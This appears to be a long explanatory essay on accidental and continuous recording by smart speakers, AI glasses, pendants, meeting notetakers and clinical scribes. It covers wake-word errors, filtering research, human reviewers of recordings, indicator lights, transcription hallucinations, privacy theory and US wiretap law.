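The most prominent recent case involves Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, whose wearers start an AI assistant by saying "Hey Meta". In October 2026, an owner wrote on Reddit that three pairs had captured ordinary conversations without the wake phrase, and that audio recordings and transcripts of them had appeared in the Meta AI app. The owner said the problem began after a recent firmware update, even though the "Respond without Hey Meta" setting was off. The owner also said the glasses' internal notification light had sometimes come on during normal conversation.

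Several other owners described similar activations. Keverenge's *Big surprise* (2026), published in Android Authority on October 13, noted that there were few reports and no evidence of a widespread problem. Android Authority had not reproduced the fault.

Meta's support staff had advised the owner to disable microphone and camera permissions, turn off the feature that detects when someone is wearing the glasses, delete the voice history and stop automatic updates, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). The owner complained that these steps would disable the product's main functions and that the staff had not explained what had gone wrong.

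Within hours of the Android Authority article, Meta told the publication, "This issue has been resolved," and added that people could review and delete their voice logs in the settings. Arntz (2026), in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase*, pointed out that Meta had not said what caused the problem, how many people it affected or what happened to the audio. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a user has since filed a proposed class action alleging that his glasses recorded several of his conversations.

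The owners' accounts point to two possible explanations. The update may have made the wake-word detector too sensitive, so that ordinary phrases triggered it more often. This would fit TechRadar's *Meta says it has fixed an issue*, which reports that turning off voice activation seemed to stop the recordings. Alternatively, something may have bypassed the detector and started the assistant directly, as the Home Mini's button did. *Meta fixes Ray-Ban smart glasses bug that would record on its own* (Schoon, 2026) reports that some affected owners had not even enabled the wake phrase, which fits the second explanation better.

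Because three pairs behaved the same way, a single defective unit is unlikely. But one owner used all three, possibly with the same phone and account, so the fault may have been outside the glasses. Without an explanation from Meta, nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix addressed the cause. The owners had a log where they could find the recordings, but the people they were talking to had no such log.

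### What the usual remedies can do

The server's second check for the wake word cannot prevent the first upload. It also cannot detect a false button press, since a genuine press doesn't come with a wake word. Dubois and colleagues suggest that manufacturers run the more accurate check on the speaker itself, which would stop rejected sounds from leaving the house, but the speakers they tested may not have had enough computing power for this.

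Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints of advertisements to stop an Echo from waking when a commercial includes the word "Alexa". In these cases the device has usually detected the wake word correctly, but in the wrong context. In the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the list of 50 fingerprints received about 40 new entries each week, mostly from current advertisements for Amazon products. For live broadcasts, Amazon's servers check whether many devices are waking to the same sound at once and, if so, stop them. Neither method helps when someone says "a lesson" at the dinner table, because no other household hears it.

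A speaker's sensitivity setting affects accidental activations from conversation as well as television. Lowering the sensitivity raises the detection threshold, which should first stop borderline sounds that wake the speaker only occasionally. It should have less effect on phrases that wake the speaker almost every time, since these probably score well above the threshold. Google introduced its sensitivity setting in April 2020, but Schönherr and colleagues left it at the default, so their results don't show how many accidental activations a lower setting would prevent.

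Schönherr and colleagues propose another option for households that want longer periods of privacy. A user would tell the speaker to ignore them, and it would stop using its cloud services until someone said the wake word three times in a row. People rarely say anything resembling "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa" by chance. Users would have to remember to turn the mode on, as they do with a mute button.

### Judging whether speech was meant for the device

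Some newer software tries to detect whether a person was talking to the device, which engineers call device-directed speech detection. It can use the words, the tone of voice and what happened just before, so it could reject a sentence even if part of it sounded exactly like the wake word. Amazon researchers described such a classifier in 2018. This kind of detection is also useful for follow-up questions, which have no wake word.

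Television dialogue is still difficult to filter out. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) presents an on-device classifier that selects which speech to pass on. Its most common false triggers were questions that television characters asked each other, such as "what did you say?", which have the same rising tone as a question to an assistant. Speech is also difficult to classify when someone gives the device a command, then turns to another person and says "do it again".

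In September 2026, researchers at Samsung published *Not All Speech Is Intent*, which tests a filter that learns from users' reactions. If a phone wakes during a television program and starts to answer, and its owner says "stop" or "I didn't ask you", the filter treats this as a sign that the activation was probably a mistake. It stores general details of the situation, such as the type of background noise and the speed of the speech, and uses them to judge later activations.

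On their 3,667 labeled interactions, of which 1,309 were unintentional, the researchers compared the filter with a baseline that used the same language model and the same information about each interaction but had no stored descriptions. Both systems gave a confidence score and blocked an activation if they were confident enough that it was unintentional. The last column covers 2,258 real commands with at least one complication, such as background noise:

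| Confidence threshold | System | Unintentional activations blocked | Real commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Baseline | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| 0.85 | With learning | 43.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Baseline | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | With learning | 40.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | Baseline | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | With learning | 18.0% | 2.8% |

At the 0.90 threshold, the learning filter blocked about 533 of the 1,309 unintentional activations, compared with 333 for the baseline, and it also blocked fewer real commands. It still let through nearly 60% of the unintentional activations.

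At 0.85, the baseline blocked more unintentional activations, but it also rejected about one in five real commands. Few people would put up with that, so the learning filter offers a better compromise, although it blocked fewer than half of the unintentional activations at every tested setting.

The paper also reports a 54% reduction in errors, which is less impressive than it sounds because the test included only interactions that the baseline had confidently misjudged. The researchers used half of these interactions to build the stored descriptions and tested the filter on the other half. The baseline's error rate on the test cases was therefore 100%, and the learning filter's was 45.7%.

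Flipping a coin would have cut errors on those cases by about 50%. It would also have reversed many of the baseline's correct decisions, but the test excluded those. On the larger set of unintentional activations and complicated commands, the error rate at 0.90 fell from 34.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 24%. That result is more informative, but it somewhat overstates the filter's performance because the set included interactions the filter had learned from. The test cases for the 54% figure came from separate sessions but could involve the same people, so neither result shows how well the filter would work for a new user.

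The filter also offers limited privacy protection because it runs after the assistant has transcribed the speech. Blocking an activation only stops the assistant from acting on a private remark. It also prevents the unexpected reply that might have alerted the user that the device was awake.

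## Devices that record continuously, and whose intention counts

A better filter can keep a smart speaker from activating by mistake, but it doesn't help with a pendant that is meant to record everything its wearer hears. A dinner guest may be equally dismayed to appear in either device's transcripts. Neither the guest nor the owner intended the speaker's recording, while the pendant's recording was unintended only by the guest.

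### Unintended by whom?

A recording can be unintended by the device's maker, its user, or the person speaking. When an Echo starts recording because "a lesson" sounded like "Alexa", none of them intended it. But a pendant that records a guest is working as its maker designed it, and its wearer switched it on, so only the guest did not intend the recording.

| What happens | Did the maker intend it? | Did the user? | Did the person speaking? |
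|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker wakes to "a lesson" | No | No | No |
| Colleagues chat after a meeting, with the notetaker still on | Yes | No | No |
| A pendant records a guest who doesn't know about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pendant records a guest who has agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Engineers can work on the error in the top row, because the maker wants to get rid of it too. They can't fix the case of the pendant and the unsuspecting guest in the same way, because a more sensitive microphone or more accurate transcription would only capture more of what the guest said.

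The devices also record very different amounts of speech. A speaker that wakes by mistake 1.5 times a day, typically for 4 seconds or less, records about 6 seconds of sound. A pendant that runs through five hours of conversation records 18,000 seconds, or 3,000 times as much.

A company may deliberately keep recordings that its device made by accident. Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* allows the company to store voice recordings that a wearer triggered unintentionally. Meta deletes these within 90 days of detecting that they were "false wakes". It may keep other recordings and transcripts for up to a year, including accidental ones that its software misses. Most users cannot opt out of this storage entirely, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, although they can delete recordings by hand.

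A pendant wearer's intention is also less simple than the table suggests. Someone who wants reminders of their own promises may have no interest in a friend's account of a divorce, but they know the pendant will record it, and the friend loses the same privacy whether or not the wearer wanted to record it.

### From the microphone to the archive

Continuous recorders generally follow the same steps. A microphone on the wearer's clothes or wrist picks up sound and sends it to a phone. The phone, or a server it forwards the sound to, transcribes the speech. Diarization software works out who spoke when. It typically splits the sound where the voice changes, computes a numerical profile of the voice in each piece, and groups similar pieces under labels such as "Speaker 1". The user can often replace a label with a name. A language model then writes a summary and picks out tasks, and the app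 adds everything to a searchable archive.

To tell voices apart, the software has to analyze everyone in range, including people nobody names. Two software engineers in California, Karynn Ikeda and Philipp Comans, both wore pendants made by the startup Limitless, and the system often mistook one for the other, according to Marketplace's *What it's like to have an AI wearable record everything you say*.

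Bee, a bracelet that Amazon acquired in 2025, starts and stops recording at the press of a button and shows a green light while it records. It also stops after 15 minutes of silence, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. Amazon says that Bee processes conversations as they happen and never stores audio. It keeps transcripts and summaries, which only the customer can read unless they choose to share them. The customer can also delete them, but the other person in the conversation has none of these controls.

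The Limitless Pendant kept the recordings as well as the transcripts. Meta bought the company in 2025 and stopped selling the pendant on December 5 that year. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, Siroker promised existing customers support throughout 2026 but withdrew the service from the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other countries. Limitless relied partly on its customers to tell other people they were being recorded. Its terms required that anyone being recorded be notified and give consent, according to Sacra's investment research note *Why Meta bought Limitless*.

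### Meeting notetakers and clinical scribes

Some meeting notetakers, including those from Otter and Fireflies, join a video call as an extra participant that everyone can see. Granola instead records the sound playing through its user's computer, so the other people on the call see nothing unusual. Sacra reports that this invisible method has begun to prevail over visible bots, partly because it causes less social friction. But the awkward extra name on the screen was how people found out about the recording. Without it, they depend on the user to tell them, which also matters in lawsuits against notetaker companies.

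In clinics, an AI scribe listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. The clinician usually starts it on a phone or computer at the beginning of the visit, then corrects and signs the draft. The finished note may be only a few paragraphs long, but the software has to process the whole visit to write it, including small talk and anything said by a spouse or child in the room. Patients who agree to "help with note-taking" may not realize this.

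### New devices from Meta and OpenAI

Meta began selling a pocket-sized AI device, the Muse Charm, for $299 in the first week of December 2026. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* that Meta says the microphone will not always be on and the device will not proactively record. The owner presses a button to start it. But Meta also markets the Charm as a notetaker, which records continuously for the length of a meeting. Meta has not said how long it keeps the meeting audio, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026).

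Before the Charm appeared, The Jerusalem Post's *Meta is developing an AI pendant* reported that Meta would start trials of a pendant as early as the coming year. It is unclear whether the Charm is that pendant or whether another is still coming.

OpenAI's home speaker is still known only from reports. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relayed a July Bloomberg story describing a portable speaker with no screen. It would have a camera and other sensors, and would learn about its owner from personal information such as emails. OpenAI reportedly planned to release it in 2027, which fits an earlier court filing covered in MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). In that filing, OpenAI said its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

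A lawsuit could push the date back. Apple alleges that OpenAI stole its trade secrets, and in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The speaker is supposed to anticipate its owner's needs, which might require it to sense the room much of the time, but how its microphone will work is not publicly known.

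### Four hard cases

**A partner in the bedroom.** When Ikeda suggested buying a pendant, Comans first told her "absolutely not", but he later agreed and got one himself. The couple switched their pendants on when the working day ended, so the recordings covered much of their time at home together, including their fights. Comans clearly intended the arrangement, but he, or anyone in his position, may not intend each recording. Someone who agreed in March may forget the pendant by June and say something in bed that they would never have agreed to record. If the software confuses the two voices, the archive may attribute the remark to the wrong partner.

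In 2024, the researcher and investor Alex Bilzerian wrote that Otter had automatically sent him a transcript of his video call with a venture capital firm. The transcript included hours of the investors' private conversation after he had left. The software had worked as designed, but the investors, who were using it, had forgotten about it. An automatic cutoff after 15 minutes of silence, such as Bee's, would not have helped, because the investors were still talking. A notetaker that stopped when the first guest left, or prompted users to confirm that it should continue, would be more useful.

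A parent who wears a pendant may tell their child's eight-year-old friend that it records. The friend may say that's fine without knowing what a searchable transcript is or how long it could last. The friend's own parents could judge that better, but they aren't there and may never hear about it. The problem is less what the friend intended than whether the friend was old enough to form a meaningful intention. The simplest solution is for the wearer to switch the pendant off.

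**A patient who mentions a relative.** A woman tells her doctor that her brother has Huntington's disease, an inherited condition. She has agreed to the AI scribe, and the doctor and the scribe's maker also intend the recording. Everyone in the room is part of the consultation, but the system now holds a diagnosis of someone who never spoke. None of the three senses of "unintended" covers him. Doctors have long written down family history, and this doctor needs it. But if the woman also mentions her brother's drinking and unpaid rent, a doctor taking notes by hand would probably leave them out, while a full transcript would include them.

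### Whether a light tells anyone

Manufacturers rely heavily on indicator lights to alert bystanders. A light alerts them only if it is on and they notice it and know what it means.

Meta's camera glasses have a white light that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep. Meta says it tested the light's brightness to make sure people could see it in the daytime. If the wearer covers the light, the camera stops working. These measures concern pictures, however. The camera-free Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses, which started shipping in October 2026, can record sound without giving bystanders a clear signal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026).

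The light may also stay off while the camera is in use. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), it stays off when the wearer uses the camera to ask the AI about their surroundings, except on the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Meta says it protects people in other ways in these cases, such as removing key identifying information. Sunglass Hut, which sells the glasses, tells customers that the light stays on throughout a "live AI" session, when the glasses listen continuously. The retailer may be describing the older model. Either way, a bystander who sees no light can't be sure that the glasses aren't listening.

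Meta leaves the light off on the grounds that people could stop noticing one that blinked for long periods. This is plausible, and it is a problem for devices that record continuously. Bee's green light stays on for as long as the device records, which could be most of the day, so the people who spend the most time with the wearer are the most likely to stop noticing it.

Research on laptops suggests that people miss lights even without months to get used to them. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) switched on the webcam light while people worked at a computer. Only 45% noticed it during tasks on the screen, and 5% noticed it while doing paperwork in front of the machine. These results may not apply directly to pendants, since someone talking to a wearer might look toward the device more often. But a person at the next table would have a worse view of a pendant's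 light than the participants, who sat directly in front of the webcam light.

### Words that nobody said

Transcription software sometimes mishears words, and it can also invent whole sentences. Models such as OpenAI's Whisper generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can produce fluent sentences during a pause or noise. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts Whisper produced from thousands of short recordings. About 38% of the inventions were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence that nobody had mentioned.

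At that rate, if a recorder cut five hours of talk into ten-second pieces, about 18 of the 1,800 transcripts would contain invented text. The number for a pendant could be higher, because clothing muffles the microphone, or lower, because many products remove silence before they transcribe. Koenecke and colleagues also ran their tests in 2023, and newer models may produce much less invented text. Invented text was more common in Whisper's transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, apparently because they pause for longer. Transcripts may therefore be least reliable for some of the people who would benefit most from a written record of their conversations.

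Deleting the audio protects privacy but makes these errors hard to catch. Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press in 2024 that Nabla, a company whose clinical scribe was based on Whisper, erased the original recordings for data safety reasons. A doctor who reviewed the note soon after the visit could correct it from memory, but a patient who disputed it a year later would have nothing to check it against. Bee's customers, and anyone else whose words appear in a Bee transcript, face the same difficulty. Deleting the audio after a few days would allow time for corrections without building up a permanent collection of voices.

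### The wearers' case and the bystanders' case

Ikeda values her pendant partly because it records things she would rather not have said. She told Marketplace that her defensive or unflattering remarks are "the stuff you really, actually need to see." Maclean Dunkin, an engineer at Limitless, wore his on a date, with the other person's knowledge, and asked the AI how he could do better. He said friends could advise him too, but "they don't have the context." Amazon says Bee's customers ask questions such as "What commitments have I made that I've lost track of?"

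These accounts come from enthusiasts, an employee and a manufacturer, and most of what they describe is convenience. The argument for recording is stronger for a person with a brain injury who can't retain a doctor's instructions, or a deaf person who follows conversations through live captions. A recorder can let them take part in a conversation without depending on someone else to repeat it.

Allie Miller, an AI consultant, learned that another speaker at a conference had secretly recorded what she thought was a private conversation. The speaker had not used one of the new AI wearables, but Miller now looks at people's wrists, necks and ears when she talks to them. "I just always have my guard up," she told Marketplace. She also objects to perfect recall itself, saying that "part of being a human is a weak memory." Always asking before recording would resolve her complaint about secrecy,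 but her objection to perfect recall would remain even if everyone had agreed.

One compromise is to record only people who have consented. Bee once indicated that it would work this way, according to eWeek, though Amazon does not mention such a filter in its current product description. Such a filter would protect strangers, but it would also remove much of what wearers want. Someone who needs to remember a doctor's instructions needs the doctor's words, and a promise to a colleague may make no sense without the colleague's request. Wearers can solve this by asking first at a medical appointment or on a date. Asking everyone is impractical on a train, where a dozen people may be within earshot, and the wearer seldom has much need for what they are saying.

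## What makes speech intimate, and who has listened to it

A couple talking in bed expect no audience, while people talking on a train usually know that strangers can hear them. Recording the couple is therefore a greater invasion of privacy, even if their conversation is dull. How much greater depends on what makes speech intimate, which people define in two main ways.

### Content or setting

Intimate speech can be defined by its content, as talk about sex, health, money, religious faith or a quarrel, or by its setting, as something said in trust to one person, whatever the subject.

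The two definitions often agree, as when a man tells his wife that he is afraid of a biopsy result. They disagree when a comedian jokes about her divorce on stage, because the subject is intimate but 500 people are listening. They also disagree when a husband tells his wife that the neighbors' new kitchen is hideous. He has revealed nothing about sex, health or money, but he would be mortified if the neighbors heard him.

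Software can apply the content definition more easily than the setting definition, because it can search a transcript for words such as "chemotherapy" or "overdraft". That search would miss the remark about the kitchen. To apply the setting definition, a device would have to work out who is in the room and how much they trust each other.

Some smart speaker owners also care whose voice is on a recording. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 52 of the 116 owners wanted to delete at least one recording they heard. About seven of the 52 gave a child's voice as a reason, and four mentioned a guest. One of these four called the recording "a very common command" but still considered deleting it because a guest had said it. Neither definition explains this reaction, since the words were ordinary and the guest was talking to the device on purpose.

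### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010), accounts for all three concerns. The theory holds that people's privacy is respected when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Nissenbaum describes each flow with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender passes it on). That condition might be confidentiality, a sale, or a court order.

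Suppose a woman at home tells her husband, "I think Dad has started drinking again." A smart speaker activates by mistake and records her, and the recording goes to a contractor who checks the assistant's accuracy.

| Parameter | The conversation | The clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The company, using her speaker |
| Recipient | Her husband | A contractor |
| Subject | Her father | Her father, and now the couple |
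| Type of information | A relative's drinking | The same, plus the sound of her voice |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Automatic upload under the company's terms |

The content definition would flag this clip because it concerns someone's health. It would not flag a clip of her complaining about her father's taste in music, even though the recipient and the transmission principle would have changed in the same way.

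Under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information that breaks a norm can still be acceptable if it serves people's interests, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old flow did. Human review can help an assistant understand more accents and wake by mistake less often. But companies could get much of that benefit from paid volunteers, and the father, whose drinking a stranger now knows about, gets almost none of it.

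### The reviewers of 2019

In 2019, journalists revealed that people were listening to recordings from all three of the leading voice assistants. Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (2019) came first, describing a team of employees and contractors working from Boston to Romania. Two workers said each reviewer went through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about one every 32 seconds. The clips came with the customer's first name, account number and device serial number, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Team At Amazon Is Listening To Echo Recordings*. Workers sometimes shared amusing clips in an internal chat room. Amazon confirmed to CNN that it hired people to listen.

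Two of the workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings. But two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, the answer was that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*

In July, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex. Their job, called grading, included deciding whether someone had activated Siri deliberately or by accident. Reviewing accidental recordings was therefore part of the job, since a company has to identify its detector's mistakes to learn from them. VentureBeat reported that the sound of a zipper could activate Siri and that accidental recordings from an Apple Watch could last 30 seconds, which is enough time for about 65 words of television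 dialogue. These details came from one anonymous whistleblower, so we can't tell from them how common such recordings were.

The evidence about Google is the strongest, because reporters at the Belgian broadcaster VRT heard the recordings themselves. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor gave them access to more than 1,000 recordings in Dutch. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reports that 153 of these were conversations in which nobody had said "Okay Google". They included bedroom conversations, arguments, parents talking to their children, and professional phone calls.

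Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but the reporters heard addresses in the recordings and used them to find the people involved. One couple immediately recognized the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers also learned who people were, because they had to look up the spelling of any name they didn't know.

One reviewer had transcribed a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress. According to VRT NWS, reviewers had no clear guidelines for such cases, and their only specific instructions on sensitive material were to mark account numbers and passwords. Those instructions define intimacy by content, and so narrowly that they leave out nearly everything a person would be upset to have overheard.

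Google acknowledged that its assistant sometimes recorded by mistake and accused the reviewer of breaking its data security policies, Rappler reported. Google also said that reviewers heard only about 0.2% of audio clips. Even at that rate, if the clips were chosen at random, there would be a 98% chance that reviewers had heard at least one of the 1,850 recordings saved by the typical owner in the survey by Malkin and colleagues. If 11% of those recordings were accidental, as the owners' answers suggest, there would be a one-in-three chance that reviewers had heard an accidental one.

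The real odds may have been higher, because Google did not choose clips entirely at random. VRT NWS reports that Google sent reviewers commands its software had trouble analyzing, so VRT's figure of about 15% doesn't show what share of all Google's recordings were accidental.

Most owners couldn't have objected to this at the time because they didn't know about it. Malkin and colleagues surveyed owners in February 2019, two months before the Bloomberg story. They asked how owners would feel about a person at the company reviewing each recording for quality control, and owners found this unacceptable for 31% of the recordings. The figure was 15% for review by a computer program.

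### The Echo that sent a message

An assistant can also send a recording of private speech to someone with no reviewer involved. In May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned to warn them. To convince them, he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

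Amazon explained that the Echo woke to a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then mistook the couple's conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched something they said to a name in their contact list. It asked them to confirm the name, and then detected the word "right". Amazon called this an unlikely string of events and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely.

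The couple felt that the Echo had invaded their privacy, even though they were talking about hardwood floors, which is not an intimate subject. If Amazon's account is correct, the Echo spoke to them twice before it sent the message, and they didn't notice. A spoken warning may be no more reliable than a light when people are absorbed in conversation.

### Meta's glasses in 2026

TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate moments* describes interviews that the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published on February 27, 2026. The interviews were with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, who labeled material from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to help train Meta's AI. They said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. According to BBC News, one man's glasses were still recording in a bedroom when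 a woman, apparently his wife, came in and undressed.

One worker assumed that the people in the videos didn't know, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Business Standard, 2026). This is plausible but hard to check, and nobody has published a count of how many of the recordings were accidental. UploadVR describes one way an accidental recording could happen. The glasses' assistant can take a picture automatically when a question seems to need one, so a false detection of "Hey Meta" may result in a photo of whatever is in front of the wearer.

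Most of these accounts concern pictures, but people also review sound from the glasses. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) says that trained reviewers work with stored voice recordings, and that Meta changes the pitch of the voices to protect privacy. This makes a voice harder to recognize but doesn't hide the words, which could include an address or a sentence like "I think Dad has started drinking again."

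Less than two months after the Swedish reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama. Sama said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs, according to SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama disputes. A Kenyan workers' organization alleges that Meta acted because the workers had spoken out.

In March, customers sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view them. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that an amended complaint, filed on August 31, adds people who never owned the glasses but appeared in someone else's recordings. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording.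 In Nissenbaum's terms, the recording reached a recipient the bystander had not agreed to. Meta disputes the allegations. More suits followed in September, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

### What the companies changed

Apple suspended grading worldwide on August 2, 2019, a week after The Guardian's story (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). On August 28, it announced that it would use recordings only from people who opted in, and that only its own employees would listen to them (Fortune, 2019). Google paused human transcription while it investigated the leak. That September, it said reviewers would hear audio only from users who had confirmed they wanted Google to store it. Amazon kept human review on by default but added a setting that lets customers opt out.

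All three companies gave the choice to the account holder. If the husband in the earlier example had opted in, his wife's remark about her father could still reach a reviewer, and neither she nor her father would have had a say.

In April 2025, before the Swedish reports, Meta removed the setting that let owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses stop it from storing their voice recordings, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025).

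Meta's product changes in 2026 concerned the recording light. In July, Meta (2026) announced an update that disables the camera if someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it. Colliander (2026) reported in *Meta släcker kameran på tusentals "pervo-glasögon"* that the company had switched off the camera for thousands of users by September. These measures protect people from wearers who film them secretly, but they do not change what reviewers can see or hear once a recording reaches Meta.

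### Is a recording harmful if nobody listens?

Reviewers hear only a small fraction of accidental recordings. Some people argue that the rest are harmful too:

1. People need to be able to talk without anyone observing them.
2. A recording ends that condition, whether or not anyone plays it.
3. Therefore, recording people without their agreement wrongs them, even if nobody listens.

One could reply that if a company deletes a clip before anyone hears it, the people in it are no worse off than if the device had not started recording.

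In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels made a good case that people need control over who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. A woman can be close to her husband partly because she tells him things she wouldn't tell her boss. If she had to assume that anyone might hear, she would speak to both in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people change their behavior around microphones. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras with microphones in ten Finnish households for six months and also logged the residents' computer and phone use. Participants hid some activities or moved them elsewhere, though most got used to the surveillance over time. The cameras probably bothered people more than the microphones did, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of recording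 speech.

Smart speakers seem to have a weaker effect. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 7.8% of owners said they had muted or unplugged their speaker to protect their privacy, in some cases before a sensitive conversation. Another owner had decided not to keep one in the bedroom. But 72% had never had privacy concerns about the device. People who worry most about microphones presumably don't buy smart speakers, so the share without concerns would probably be lower among guests, who didn't choose to have one in the room.

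This evidence doesn't fully answer the reply about the deleted clip. People change what they say because they believe a device may be recording, and a clip they never learn about can't affect that belief. Many of the 100 people Le and colleagues surveyed were surprised that an assistant could record a private conversation. People who don't trust a smart speaker can also hold back around it even if it has never made a mistake. The loss of candor is therefore a harm of having unreliable microphones in homes generally, and it is hard to attribute any of it to one unheard clip.

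The second premise depends on what counts as observation. If observation requires a human listener, the couple are not observed until someone plays the recording. If any processing of sound counts, nobody can have a private conversation near a smart speaker with a rolling buffer, a conclusion few owners would accept. It is more defensible to say that a recording puts the couple's words under someone else's control. They can no longer rely on the sound having faded, so their privacy depends on the company's restraint and the honesty of its staff. The VRT leak showed how one contractor could defeat both safeguards.

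How long the company keeps the clip therefore matters a great deal. When Amazon's server rejects a false activation after a second or two, there is little to control. Meta allows itself 90 days to delete "false wakes", which is long enough for a reviewer or hacker to get to them, or for a court to order Meta to hand them over.

Even a short clip can be misused. In 2023, Microsoft researchers showed that their speech generator VALL-E could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second sample. *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) reviews research on inferring a speaker's age, emotions, health and other traits from the voice alone. Many of these inferences are unreliable for any one person, but wrongly guessing that someone is depressed can also harm them. Deleting the audio prevents these harms only if nobody has analyzed it first. A company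 could compute a voice profile as soon as the sound arrives, then delete the clip and keep the profile.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because a person can be wronged without being harmed. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who slips into someone's house, naps in the bed and leaves everything as it was. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, but most people would say the stranger had no right to be there. Recording a bedroom conversation seems similar, even if no one ever listens to it.

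The comparison is weaker in one respect, since the stranger meant to enter and the speaker's maker did not mean to record. A neighbor who overhears an argument through a thin wall wrongs nobody. But a company that sells millions of speakers knows that some will wake by mistake, and it chooses the threshold that determines roughly how often. It is more like a builder who knowingly puts up thin walls, because it accepts some accidental recordings to avoid annoying customers with a stricter threshold.

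The argument therefore succeeds as a claim about wrongs, though the wrong is slight when the clip lasts a second and the company discards it immediately. The reply is right that such a clip usually does no harm, but it is much less convincing when the company keeps the clip, because nobody can know in advance that it will go unheard. The couple in Portland would have had no reason to complain of harm if their Echo had deleted their conversation about floors. Instead, the recording reached someone they knew, and no Amazon employee had to listen to it for that to happen.

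## Accidental recording under wiretap law

The Portland couple whose Echo sent their conversation to an employee might not have won a lawsuit, because American wiretap laws punish intentional recording and Amazon described the episode as an unlikely string of errors. Since 2019, Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta have all faced class actions over unwanted recordings, and each can argue that an accidental activation is by definition unintentional.

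### The federal Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968, protects face-to-face conversations as well as phone calls. Its central provision, the US Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), applies to anyone who "intentionally intercepts" a communication. It also applies to anyone who intentionally uses or discloses the contents of a communication they know, or have reason to know, was illegally intercepted. Violators can go to prison for up to five years.

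The US Code defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. An "oral communication" is something a person says while expecting that nobody is intercepting it, in circumstances that justify the expectation. A couple talking in their kitchen meet this test, but someone shouting into a phone on a crowded train probably doesn't. A smart speaker that only holds sound in its rolling buffer probably intercepts nothing, because the company never acquires the words, but the legal difficulty begins when the sound reaches the company's server.

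The federal Wiretap Act requires only one-party consent. Anyone taking part in a conversation may record it or let someone else record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or tort. Consent must come before the recording, so an unlawful clip does not become lawful because the device's owner later finds it and doesn't object.

People can sue over illegal recordings of their own speech. Under *§ 2520* of the US Code, a court may award their actual losses plus any profits the violator made, or a fixed sum if that is larger. The fixed sum is $10,000, or $100 for each day of violation if the violation lasts more than 100 days. Someone could receive $10,000 for a single recording that caused them no financial loss.

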